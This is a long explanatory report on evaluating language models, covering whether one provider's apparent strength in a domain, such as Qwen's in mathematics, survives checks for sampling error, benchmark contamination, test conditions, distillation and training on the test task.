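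Epoch AI's essay describes two possible explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so improving it raises all the scores. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Adding legal text might do little for law in particular in the deep world, whereas in the contingent world developers have to work on law to raise the score in law.

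Claudiness is mild evidence for the contingent world, as the essay argues. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task in many steps, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. But this is weak evidence about the effect of pretraining data, because developers can train a model to operate a computer with reinforcement learning, and a company's priorities affect its post-training at least as much as its choice of web pages. Also, none of the benchmarks with large weights tests law or medicine.

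### Families with several skills

Provider effects and the general component can be combined in one model. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, give each model family several efficiencies, one for each skill, where Mertens and colleagues give each developer a single number. The ability of model i in family l is a list of skills:

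θ_i = α_l + βᵀx_i

Here x_i contains the logarithms of the model's parameter count and number of training tokens, and the product of those two logarithms. The matrix β converts these into skills in the same way for every family. The family effect α_l is how much stronger or weaker a family's models are on each skill than other families' models of the same size trained on the same amount of text. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on a weighted sum of its skills, with an allowance for guessing.

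Suppose, with invented numbers, that family A has an effect of 0.4 on mathematics and −0.1 on common sense, while family B has effects of −0.2 and 0.3. At equal size and training tokens, A leads B by 0.6 in mathematics and trails it by 0.4 in common sense. The difference between these two results, 1.0, is A's strength in mathematics relative to common sense, compared with B and with scale taken out. This is much closer to a measure of domain strength than a single provider effect is.

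Cai and colleagues fitted the statistical model to 285 language models in 170 families, using 12 benchmarks from two versions of a public leaderboard. Going from one skill to three improved the fit sharply, but going beyond four improved it little. They linked the four skills to tests of mathematics, instruction following, common sense and logical puzzles. So even after accounting for scale, one number per family isn't enough to describe open models.

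However, families that were efficient at the logical puzzles also tended to be efficient at mathematics and common sense, with correlations above 0.5. These family effects are what remains after accounting for model size and training tokens, so greater scale alone can't explain why some families are better at all three. A cleaner corpus or a better learning rate could explain it.

Cai and colleagues also count a fine-tuned version as a separate family, so Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct each get their own effects. The effect of a base family therefore excludes later instruction tuning, which makes it better evidence about pretraining than the provider effects above. But they define a family as models that share similar training data, architecture and pretraining methods, so these factors are collinear by definition. A high α_l for mathematics could come from more mathematical text, or equally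 from a design or training schedule that happens to suit mathematics.

Each family also has few models, 1.7 on average. When a family has only one model, it is impossible to tell a family effect from a peculiarity of that model, so the method pulls the family's estimate towards the average. Only about 98 of the 285 models appear on both leaderboards, so most lack scores on half or nearly half of the benchmarks.

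## Is a provider's apparent strength in a domain real?

A provider's lead in one domain may come from the scoring scale, the testing procedure, luck with the questions, or training aimed at the test itself. Each has a remedy, and it makes sense to rule them out before looking for a cause in the provider's training data.

### Sampling error

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions its makers could have asked, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures this variation. For a model that gets a share p of n questions right, it is:

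standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or 4 percentage points. The gap between two such scores, if they are independent, has a standard error of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, because both scores contribute error. By the usual 5% test, the gap must be about twice its standard error, here 11 points, to count as more than chance.

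Domain strength is even noisier, because it is the difference between two gaps. In the earlier invented example, model A led model B by 20 points in law and 4 in medicine. If each test had 100 questions, that 16-point domain strength would have a standard error of nearly 9 points, so it would not be statistically significant at the 5% level.

People often skip this calculation. Dartmouth's *AI Model Benchmark Comparison* (2026), a guide for users of the college's chat service, compares Google's Gemma 4 31B with OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Gemma scores 84.3% and GPT-OSS 80.1%, which the guide calls "a clear difference". But the test has only 198 questions, so the gap's standard error is about 3.8 points. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 27% of the time.

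Comparing two models question by question can reduce the standard error without adding questions. Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions. Both get the same 72 right and the same 12 wrong, while A alone gets 13 right and B alone gets 3. A scores 85% and B 75%. If the scores came from separate sets of questions, the 10-point gap would have a standard error of 5.6 points and would not be statistically significant. But the 84 questions on which the models agree don't help show which is better. Using the difference on each question gives a standard error of 3.9 points, which makes the gap significant. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing these paired differences, which readers can't calculate from the two overall scores alone.

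Other things make the error larger than the simple formula gives. Questions about the same passage are not independent, so 100 questions on ten contracts provide less information than 100 on separate contracts. Models also usually pick their words partly at random, and according to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, a model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the published gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If so, the true errors are roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times the published ones.

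### Many subjects, many chances

MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, has 57 subjects. If two models were equally good at all of them, their scores would still differ significantly at the 5% level in about three subjects by chance. Anyone who searches the subjects for the largest gaps will therefore nearly always find an apparent strength.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 57 subjects, a gap must be large enough that chance would produce it less than 0.09% of the time, which means about 3.3 standard errors instead of 2. For two models near 80% on 100 questions each, the required gap rises from 11 points to about 19. Holm's correction is a little less strict. It divides the 5% by 57 for the most significant result, by 56 for the next, by 55 for the one after, and so on, and stops at the first result that misses its threshold.

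*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) applied both corrections to six open models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. The models answered the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the best scored 5.3 points higher than the worst. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did afterwards. One of those three narrowly missed significance under another defensible method.

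These comparisons used overall scores. Looking for domain strengths in the same data would be much less reliable, because the 14 subjects average only about 107 questions each. It would also involve 210 comparisons, and about ten of them would look significant at the 5% level without correction even if all six models were equally good at everything.

Correcting for multiple comparisons also hides real differences of 10 or 15 points on small tests. A researcher who chooses law as the subject of interest before seeing any scores doesn't have to correct for the other 56 subjects. One who notices a lead in law only afterwards can check it on a second legal test.

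### Ceilings

Scores near 100% leave little room for improvement. Suppose provider B's model leads provider A's by 60% to 50% on a hard law test and by 93% to 90% on an easy medical one. B seems to have a particular strength in law because its lead there is 10 percentage points, against 3 in medicine. In log-odds, which stretch the scale near its ends, both leads are about 0.4, so the apparent strength in law comes from the difference in difficulty between the tests.

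Percentage points can also hide a domain strength. A lead of 55% to 50% in law and one of 97% to 92% in medicine are both 5 points, but the lead in medicine is about five times as large in log-odds.

Using log-odds removes this distortion but can't add information that the test doesn't contain. With 100 questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of 0.2 in log-odds, while a score of 97% has one of about 0.6 because it depends on just three wrong answers. Harder questions are the only real remedy for this imprecision.

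Item response models, which psychologists developed for human exams, take account of the difficulty of each question. A common version is:

probability of a correct answer = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ again turns a number into a probability. A model gains little credit for questions that nearly every model gets right. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) fitted this formula to the results of 102 language models. A separate ability scale for each benchmark worked better than one scale for all of them, which further suggests that a single general level doesn't describe models completely.

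### Test conditions

Two models' scores may also come from different versions of a test with the same name. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, a tester can have the model score each answer separately, or list the four options and have it pick a letter. This choice can greatly change the gap between models. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared models trained before and after November 2023, adjusting for training compute. The newer models led by 0.1 points when the answers were scored separately and by 12.0 points when the options were listed. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the same change in format increased their lead from 1.2 points to 11.4.

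How much a model seems to know also depends on how much reasoning the tester allows. The models that Calderon and colleagues tested recalled more facts when they could reason first, so a provider's model will seem more knowledgeable if the provider tests it at the highest reasoning setting. Search tools can also hide gaps in knowledge, as an abstract in the prompt did for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

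The remedy is for one tester to run every model with the same prompts, reasoning budget and tools. Even then, a prompt may suit one model better than another, so it is better to use several.

Published scores seldom meet this standard, and providers also choose which results to publish. If a company runs 20 benchmarks and announces its five best, readers can't apply Bonferroni's correction for that selection because they don't know about the other 15. When Dartmouth's guide compared Gemma and GPT-OSS, the two providers' documents had only three benchmarks in common. The guide based its conclusion about mathematical skill on GPQA Diamond, a science test, because science often needs mathematics.

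### Contamination and training on the test task

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data. The model can then recite answers it couldn't work out, so its score overstates its ability on new questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found base models that reproduced complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. It also describes a music task in which Kimi-K3.1-Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, listed the four vocal ranges that a hidden test checks, though the task's instructions don't mention them. The music case is weaker evidence of contamination, because vocal ranges are textbook knowledge.

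Outsiders usually can't measure contamination directly, because most developers publish no figures on the overlap between training and test data, and nobody else can calculate them without the training data (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *Position*). Outsiders can instead write new questions or alter old ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that scores dropped sharply when another group, Lo and Lo, slightly changed the requirements or starting code of familiar tasks.

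Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test during training. It differs from training on the test itself because the actual questions never have to appear in the training data, and it breaks no rules. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer text to pretraining, or choose the data mix that gives small models the best benchmark scores.

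Some methods select training data by its similarity to benchmark examples. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes one that scores a sample of 10 million documents for this similarity, trains a classifier on the scores, and uses it to rank the whole pool. Even the top documents were only moderately similar to the benchmark examples, so the method mostly finds related text, not copies. If the benchmark is a medical exam, the method adds medical text but favours the kinds that help with that exam. A higher score could then come from broader medical knowledge, better preparation for the exam or both.

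### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' remedy is to train every model on the same task before testing it. They used 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted this equation to their accuracy on each benchmark:

accuracy = g + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × new

Here g is the score from guessing, C is training compute, and c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing. The variable "new" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the advantage of the newer models at equal compute. The cutoff is November 2023 because developers' reports began to mention instruction data and similar practices around then.

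The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions (30 million tokens) from other multiple-choice tests. For GSM8K, the school mathematics test, they used about 600,000 problems with solutions (200 million tokens).

| Newer models' lead at equal compute (points) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shared training | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| After the shared training | 0.5 | 0.5 |

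Neither of the remaining leads was statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the shared training, as we would expect if the newer models had already received similar training.

The researchers also produced the lead on purpose by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the same data. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After both groups had further task training, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

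The shared training also changed how providers compared. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models beat Meta's Llama 2 and EleutherAI's Pythia, and every Pythia model scored about the same as guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same trend with compute. Qwen 1.5's original lead probably came from its data, since its pretraining mix included instruction data. That data seems to have helped by giving the models practice at the task, so the lead is weak evidence that Alibaba had collected better text about the exam's subjects.

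The evidence is stronger for MMLU than for mathematics. A model can't learn much law or medicine from 30 million tokens of unrelated multiple-choice questions, and the newer models' lead on MMLU also fell below one point when the answers were scored separately, without any fine-tuning. The lead was therefore mostly skill at multiple-choice questions. In contrast, a model probably does learn some mathematics from 200 million tokens of worked solutions. If a provider had built a real strength by pretraining on mathematical text, fine-tuning every competitor on the same solutions could erase its lead. The method would then show which model is best after fine-tuning, which may not be the best model as released.

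Newer models have also made some progress that equal scores at equal compute don't show. Many of them are small for their training compute because their developers trained them on more text than is most efficient, which should have lowered their scores. After the shared training, Llama 3 8B nearly matched Llama 2 70B, which used similar training compute but is far more expensive to run.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy takes a lot of fine-tuning, and that suitable data is expensive or unavailable for many tasks. The tester must also be able to change the model's parameters, which rules out most comparisons of leading commercial models.

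The tester's choice of training data could also decide which provider looks better. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small Qwen mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by over 16% depending on the dataset.

Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. Reinforcement learning on that question first teaches the model the format. The model then answers each benchmark question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one, without using the true answers. Using a different starting question changed the MATH500 score by less than 1%.

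Wang and Heckel applied this to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model and to versions of it fine-tuned for mathematics. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions scored 27 points higher than the base model on average. After all the models received the same preparation, that lead nearly disappeared, though a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 model stayed ahead. Llama models showed a similar pattern, which matters because contamination may have inflated Qwen's mathematics scores.

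The new method trains on the test's own questions, which seems to recreate the problem it is meant to solve. To check, the researchers trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half, and scores on the two halves were very close. A harder problem to fix is that rewarding agreement helps only when a model's most common answer is right, so a model that starts with mostly wrong answers may gain nothing.

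They also tried a clinical test in which models diagnose patients from their history, examination findings, laboratory results and scans. Base models did badly at first, but were about as accurate as doctors after the preparation. A low score on a specialist benchmark can come from unfamiliarity with an unusual task, so it doesn't show that a model's training data lacked medicine.

### Predicting fresh text

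Another approach is to measure how well a base model predicts new text from each domain, in bits per byte, instead of asking it questions. Private text, or text written after the models' training ended, can't have been in the training data. This kind of test has no answer options to practise on, and a modest collection of text contains millions of tokens. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, a benchmark that measures prediction separately in 546 English and code domains.

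OpenAI's figures from November 2026 are the best-known recent example, but they cover only code. Cotra and Denain calculate that the loss on the company's private codebase fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) relays some of Pachocki's loss values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. The losses use natural logarithms, so the typical probability the models gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

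The figures cover only code, so they can't show whether OpenAI is stronger there than in other fields. They are also losses per token, and the blogger TheZvi (2026) mentions a concern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they may not account for a change of tokenizer after GPT-4. Kaplan published a similar curve for Anthropic's models in December, but ranking the two companies would require losses on the same text, adjusted for their tokenizers.

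A comparison with several domains comes from Magic, a startup that is developing its own coding models and therefore has an interest in the result. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) gives bits per byte for several open base models, of which these are three (lower is better):

| Text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nvidia Nemotron 3 Ultra | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.202 | 0.203 | 0.205 |
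| Computer science papers | 0.437 | 0.434 | 0.458 |
| Physics papers | 0.422 | 0.425 | 0.440 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.354 | 0.360 | 0.367 |
| Worked solutions to mathematics problems | 0.678 | 0.619 | 0.695 |

DeepSeek's and Nvidia's models are nearly tied on code and physics, and without error bars it is impossible to tell which is ahead. The large difference is in worked solutions, where Nvidia's loss is 9% lower. Its loss is 2% higher on mathematics papers, so calling it "good at mathematics" would be too broad. A newer Kimi model wrote the solutions, so the test partly measures how well a model predicts another model's style of reasoning. Nvidia's model may have had more practice on machine-written solutions, which would be another form of training on the test task.

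Magic took some sensible precautions. It removed text that overlapped with its own training data, and it prepared the test documents with different software from its training pipeline, because models can learn the quirks of the software that extracts text from a page. It couldn't check its competitors' training data, but any overlap there would favor the competitors. The company also found that some of the standard software for running open models has faults that can distort the probabilities. Still, Magic chose the texts, and much of the code came from its own codebase and other startups.

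In a more independent comparison of open models, Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text. He used three datasets of each, all newer than the models' training data. The losses on the three groups correlated strongly, so a model that predicts code well usually predicts web pages well too. Correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker, so models may still have domain strengths in narrower fields.

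Calculating bits per byte requires the probability a model assigns to each token, and the companies behind Claude, Gemini and GPT don't release their base models. The metric therefore can't settle most arguments about commercial models unless the companies measure their own models on a shared set of texts.

Loss also doesn't measure accuracy on tasks. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) makes this point about OpenAI's chart. According to TheZvi, the chart shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning. A domain strength that comes from post-training won't show up in a base model's loss.

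Even a strength that comes from pretraining may look small, because the average includes the ordinary English on a specialist page. A model could be much better at predicting the right drug name but only slightly better at predicting the words around it.

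## Can a strength be traced to a provider's pretraining data?

Outsiders can rarely trace a model's strength to its provider's pretraining data, because most providers don't publish the data and several other causes can produce the same strength. The best evidence comes from changing one model's training data and checking whether it catches up with a stronger model. Researchers have done this in mathematics by giving Meta's Llama more mathematical text and comparing it with Alibaba's Qwen. Their results show that data can produce a strength like Qwen's, but they don't show which of Alibaba's choices made Qwen strong in mathematics.

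### Other causes of a real strength

Suppose a provider's model beats its competitors in medicine, and the lead holds up on new questions under identical test conditions. The provider may have pretrained it on more or better medical text. But there are other possibilities:

- The model may simply be larger, which helps most with rare facts, and medicine has many of those.
- The provider may have added medical questions and answers in mid-training. The provider chose that text too, but a few billion tokens at the end of training are not the same thing as a large medical share of the whole corpus.
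- Post-training may have rewarded the model for working through cases carefully.
- The provider may have trained the model on the answers of another company's model, in which case the strength began there.
- The medical text may come from a public corpus that competitors also use. In that case, the text can't explain a lead over them, and something else must.

Several of these can be true at once. Outsiders can check the size of an open model but seldom the rest, and the last two depend on what other companies did.

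### Training on another company's model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The practice seems to be widespread. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job notices and other documents found that Chinese organisations use the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers also now build products on Chinese open models.

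Companies differ in how much they distill competitors' models. ByteDance's founder reportedly barred its researchers from doing so and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Consistent with that report, *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), an early attempt to measure distillation, found low levels in ByteDance's Doubao, as well as in Claude and Gemini. But it relied partly on how closely one model's answers resemble another's, and two models can give similar answers without either having learned from the other.

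Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, developed a better test, which compares a model with an earlier version of itself. For each possible teacher, they calculate:

score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the later version

Both losses are measured on the teacher's answers. In an invented example, training lowers the loss on teacher A's answers from 1.00 in the earlier version to 0.60 in the later one, and on teacher B's answers from 0.55 to 0.50. A is the more likely teacher because the loss fell by 0.40 on its answers and only 0.05 on B's. The later version's lower loss on B's answers may just mean that they are easier to predict.

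Rawat and colleagues tested the method on 19 student models they had distilled themselves, and it identified the right teacher from four candidates every time. Using only the later version's loss did little better than guessing for one teacher and never identified the other two.

They then applied it to released models. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, the best match among the candidate teachers was DeepSeek's R1. If Alibaba did train QwQ on R1's answers, some of QwQ's skill in mathematics came from DeepSeek's work. The evidence is only suggestive, because the candidates may themselves be distilled from one another, and the real teacher could be a similar model that wasn't on the list. The researchers describe the ancestry of current models as "heavily entangled", and had trouble finding pairs of models they could be sure were unrelated.

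The method also assumes a single teacher and a final round of fine-tuning on that teacher's answers. A provider that mixes several models' outputs into pretraining might escape detection. The tester needs the probabilities that both versions of the student give to each token, which rules out most commercial models.

### Shared mistakes

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which shared training text could explain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. For 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 open models on another leaderboard, which had more options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

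On the first leaderboard, sharing a provider raised this agreement by only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered much more, since two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. On the second leaderboard, sharing a provider added about 7 points and sharing an architecture about 8, though an architecture label such as "Llama" can also identify a model family with its own training data.

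Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 3,000 of some 14,000 questions (22%), and gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of those (99.87%). Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. Independent training on similar web pages could hardly produce such a close match, so one model probably derives from the other or both from a common source. Treating them as two providers with separate corpora would count the same evidence twice.

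For most pairs of models, though, shared errors are weak evidence of shared training data. Two models may choose the same wrong option because it is tempting to anyone who half knows the subject. Some answer keys are also wrong, so two models that both give the true answer are counted as making the same mistake. Wrong answer keys would also help explain why accurate models agree more.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, has a similar problem. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predicted the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The study suggests overlapping training data as one cause, along with similar post-training and architectures. But it defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so the errors can be correlated for that reason alone. Three forecasters who knew nothing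 and answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

Overlap between corpora makes it harder to trace a strength to one provider's data, even when no provider has copied another. If two companies start from Common Crawl's web pages, a difference between their models must come from how they filtered and weighted the pages, from their private sources, or from something other than data.

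### Three models and one conclusion

*Probing the Knowledge Boundary* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how researchers can go from a difference between model families to a claim about their pretraining data. The study tried to map everything a model can state about a subject. Its software prompts the model to divide the subject into five parts and each part into five more, then asks for facts about each of the 25 topics until few new ones appear. The software merges duplicates, and a judge model, DeepSeek-V3.1, rejects statements that are false, vague or incomplete.

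The study calls the share of a model's distinct statements that pass the judge its accuracy. Recall is the number of statements that pass, divided by the number in the combined list from all the models being compared. These are the results for three models of similar size:

| Subject | Measure (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | Accuracy | 89.2 | 86.9 | 77.1 |
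| | Recall | 30.0 | 38.2 | 32.7 |
| Machine learning systems | Accuracy | 91.5 | 80.9 | 82.3 |
| | Recall | 29.7 | 36.4 | 36.0 |
| Probabilistic methods | Accuracy | 83.4 | 93.5 | 79.8 |
| | Recall | 23.6 | 43.2 | 34.7 |

Qwen has the highest recall and Llama the lowest in every subject, but the accuracy ranking varies by subject. Llama is 10.6 points more accurate than Qwen in machine learning systems and 10.1 points less accurate in probabilistic methods. Yang and colleagues conclude that the training data determines how good a model's knowledge is in each subject. They suggest that Meta's corpus favours practical, code-related text and that Alibaba's has more mathematics and theory.

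There is a reasonable case for tracing these differences to pretraining data. The models are close in size and went through the same procedure. Llama is slightly larger but has the lowest recall, so size doesn't explain Qwen's lead in recall. A difference in overall ability can't explain why one model leads in some subjects and another leads in others, but a difference in data could. The judge was also fairly reliable, as people who checked 96 of its decisions agreed with about 90% of them.

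However, the study never changes or measures the training data. The three families also differ in architecture, tokenizer, amount of training text and post-training, and any of these could contribute to the swing. The claim that Meta's corpus is more practical rests on Llama's better results in practical subjects, so those results aren't independent evidence for it.

The DeepSeek model is a particular problem because it shares most of its pretraining data with Qwen, so it doesn't add a third independent corpus. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's answers, and Yang and colleagues themselves compare it with "base Qwen". Yet the two models' accuracy differs by 13.7 points in probabilistic methods and 9.8 in deep learning. These gaps are about as large as the largest ones between Llama and Qwen. Later training can evidently produce gaps as large as the ones the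 study attributes to pretraining data.

Another of the study's experiments supports the same conclusion. Qwen 2.5 7B Coder, a version trained further for programming, was 60.1% accurate in probabilistic methods, compared with 81.0% for the general version. Both versions have the same developer, architecture and number of parameters.

The measurements may also not be very repeatable. The general Qwen model scores 81.0% in probabilistic methods in that experiment but 93.5% in the three-model comparison. Llama 3.1 8B scores 80.3% in deep learning in an experiment on model size but 89.2% in the three-model comparison. If these are the same models, as their names suggest, the results vary between experiments by about as much as they vary between model families. At 81.0%, Qwen would trail Llama in probabilistic methods instead of leading by ten points.

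The recall figures have a different flaw. In each subject, the three models' recalls add up to between 101% and 102%. The total would be far higher if the models often stated the same facts, because a shared fact counts towards the recall of every model that states it. In deep learning, merging duplicates removed only 75 of the models' 8,994 acceptable statements. Three models that have all read about neural networks surely have more than 75 facts in common. The software probably treats different wordings of a fact as different facts, so recall mostly measures how many statements a model writes. Qwen wrote the most in all three subjects and Llama the fewest.

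The conclusion about data may still be right, since experiments that vary the corpus find such effects. But the study shows only that the three models produce different kinds of statements.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) faced a similar choice in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* and were more cautious. A network computes a list of numbers for each token of a prompt, and they measured how closely the distances between these lists resemble distances on a branching tree. A score of 0 means a perfect tree. In the final layer, the typical scores of six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.43 for a Llama model to 0.63 for a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters within a family changed the score by only about 0.03.

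A large gap between families and a small effect of size do not show that data is responsible, because the families also differ in architecture, tokenizer and post-training. The researchers note this and decline to name one cause. Their results support that decision, since later training by the same company moved Qwen from above Llama to below it. On programming problems, the base Qwen model scored 0.68 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.52, but the version of Qwen trained for code and instructions scored 0.44. The atlas measures geometry rather than accuracy, but explaining a difference in accuracy raises the same problem.

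### Qwen and mathematics: random rewards

Qwen's skill at mathematics is the most closely studied domain strength of any model family. Many open models have improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, but Qwen models improve a great deal and Llama models of similar size improve much less.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on the competition problems in MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. The same procedure often produced no improvement in Llama 3 or in OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3.

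Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so they can't have taught Qwen any mathematics and must have brought out something it had already learned. Shao and colleagues point to a side effect of the training algorithm, which typically keeps a token's probability within 20% of its old value in each step. In an example from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a token with a probability of 0.5 must stay between 0.4 and 0.6, while a token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02. No probability can reach 1.02, so the limit never stops that token's probability from rising. Over many steps, random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model was already likely to do.

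Qwen often wrote out a computer program as part of its reasoning, without running it. The share of answers containing such a program rose from 65% to more than 90% during training with random rewards. If these answers are more often correct, producing more of them raises the score.

Part of the gain also comes from a low starting score, which makes any later improvement look larger. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with official or standardised results, and found discrepancies. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much worse on MATH-500 when the prompt uses the official chat format, and that much of the apparent gain only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to what it could already do without that format.

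The random-reward result therefore supports the claim that something in Qwen's earlier training gave it useful behaviour that Llama lacks. The source could have been good mathematical text, worked solutions in code or the test problems themselves.

### Had Qwen seen the test?

Wu and colleagues tested the last possibility by giving models only the first part of each problem and asking them to continue. A model that has never seen a problem can hardly guess how it ends. This table gives the share of problems that each model completed word for word from the first 60%:

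| Test (% completed exactly) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC (competition problems) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 (competition problems) | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath (university problems) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (2025 version) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which came out after the Qwen models, the figures were 2% and 1%. This pattern is hard to explain unless the older problems were in Qwen's training data, probably many times over. The mathematical version reproduces more of them than the general one, so the extra mathematical training seems to have included more copies.

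The researchers generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps to test whether random rewards work without memorised answers. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. They conclude that contamination, not mathematical ability, explains the random-reward effect on MATH-500.

Contamination inflates Qwen's lead in mathematics on older tests, but Qwen still leads on new ones. On the new arithmetic problems, training with correct rewards raised Qwen's score above the best of 16 attempts by the model before that training. The same training did not do this for Llama. Wu and colleagues accept that Qwen is better at mathematics than Llama. These results do not show how large Qwen's lead on MATH-500 would be if the problems had not leaked.

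### The dispute in 2026

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for memorisation inside the network. During training with spurious rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B became better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text of problem and answer. In Llama and OLMo, both predictions got worse. The researchers traced the effect to a few middle layers of Qwen's network, and could raise or lower its score on the affected tests by strengthening or weakening particular neurons there. The newer Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of contamination.

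Some of their reasoning is weaker. They chose MinervaMath as one of their two main examples of contamination because scores on it rose sharply under spurious rewards, but Qwen could reproduce almost none of that benchmark in Wu and colleagues' completion test. The choice is also circular, because it treats the rise in scores as proof of the contamination that is supposed to explain it.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that random rewards can raise scores without any leaked questions. They used saved copies of OLMo 2 7B from different stages of its training, so the architecture and size stayed the same, and tested them on newly generated arithmetic word problems. At the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, random rewards added an average of 4.3 points. After just 5 billion tokens of mid-training on a more selective mix, they added 26.8 points.

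This large change came with only about 0.1% more text, which suggests that mid-training is the stage that matters. But results varied widely between runs. Four of the eight reached between 59% and 78%, and the others gained far less. Across 12 copies from mid-training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three. OLMo 2's mid-training also uses a different learning rate schedule, so the new data mix may not be the only cause.

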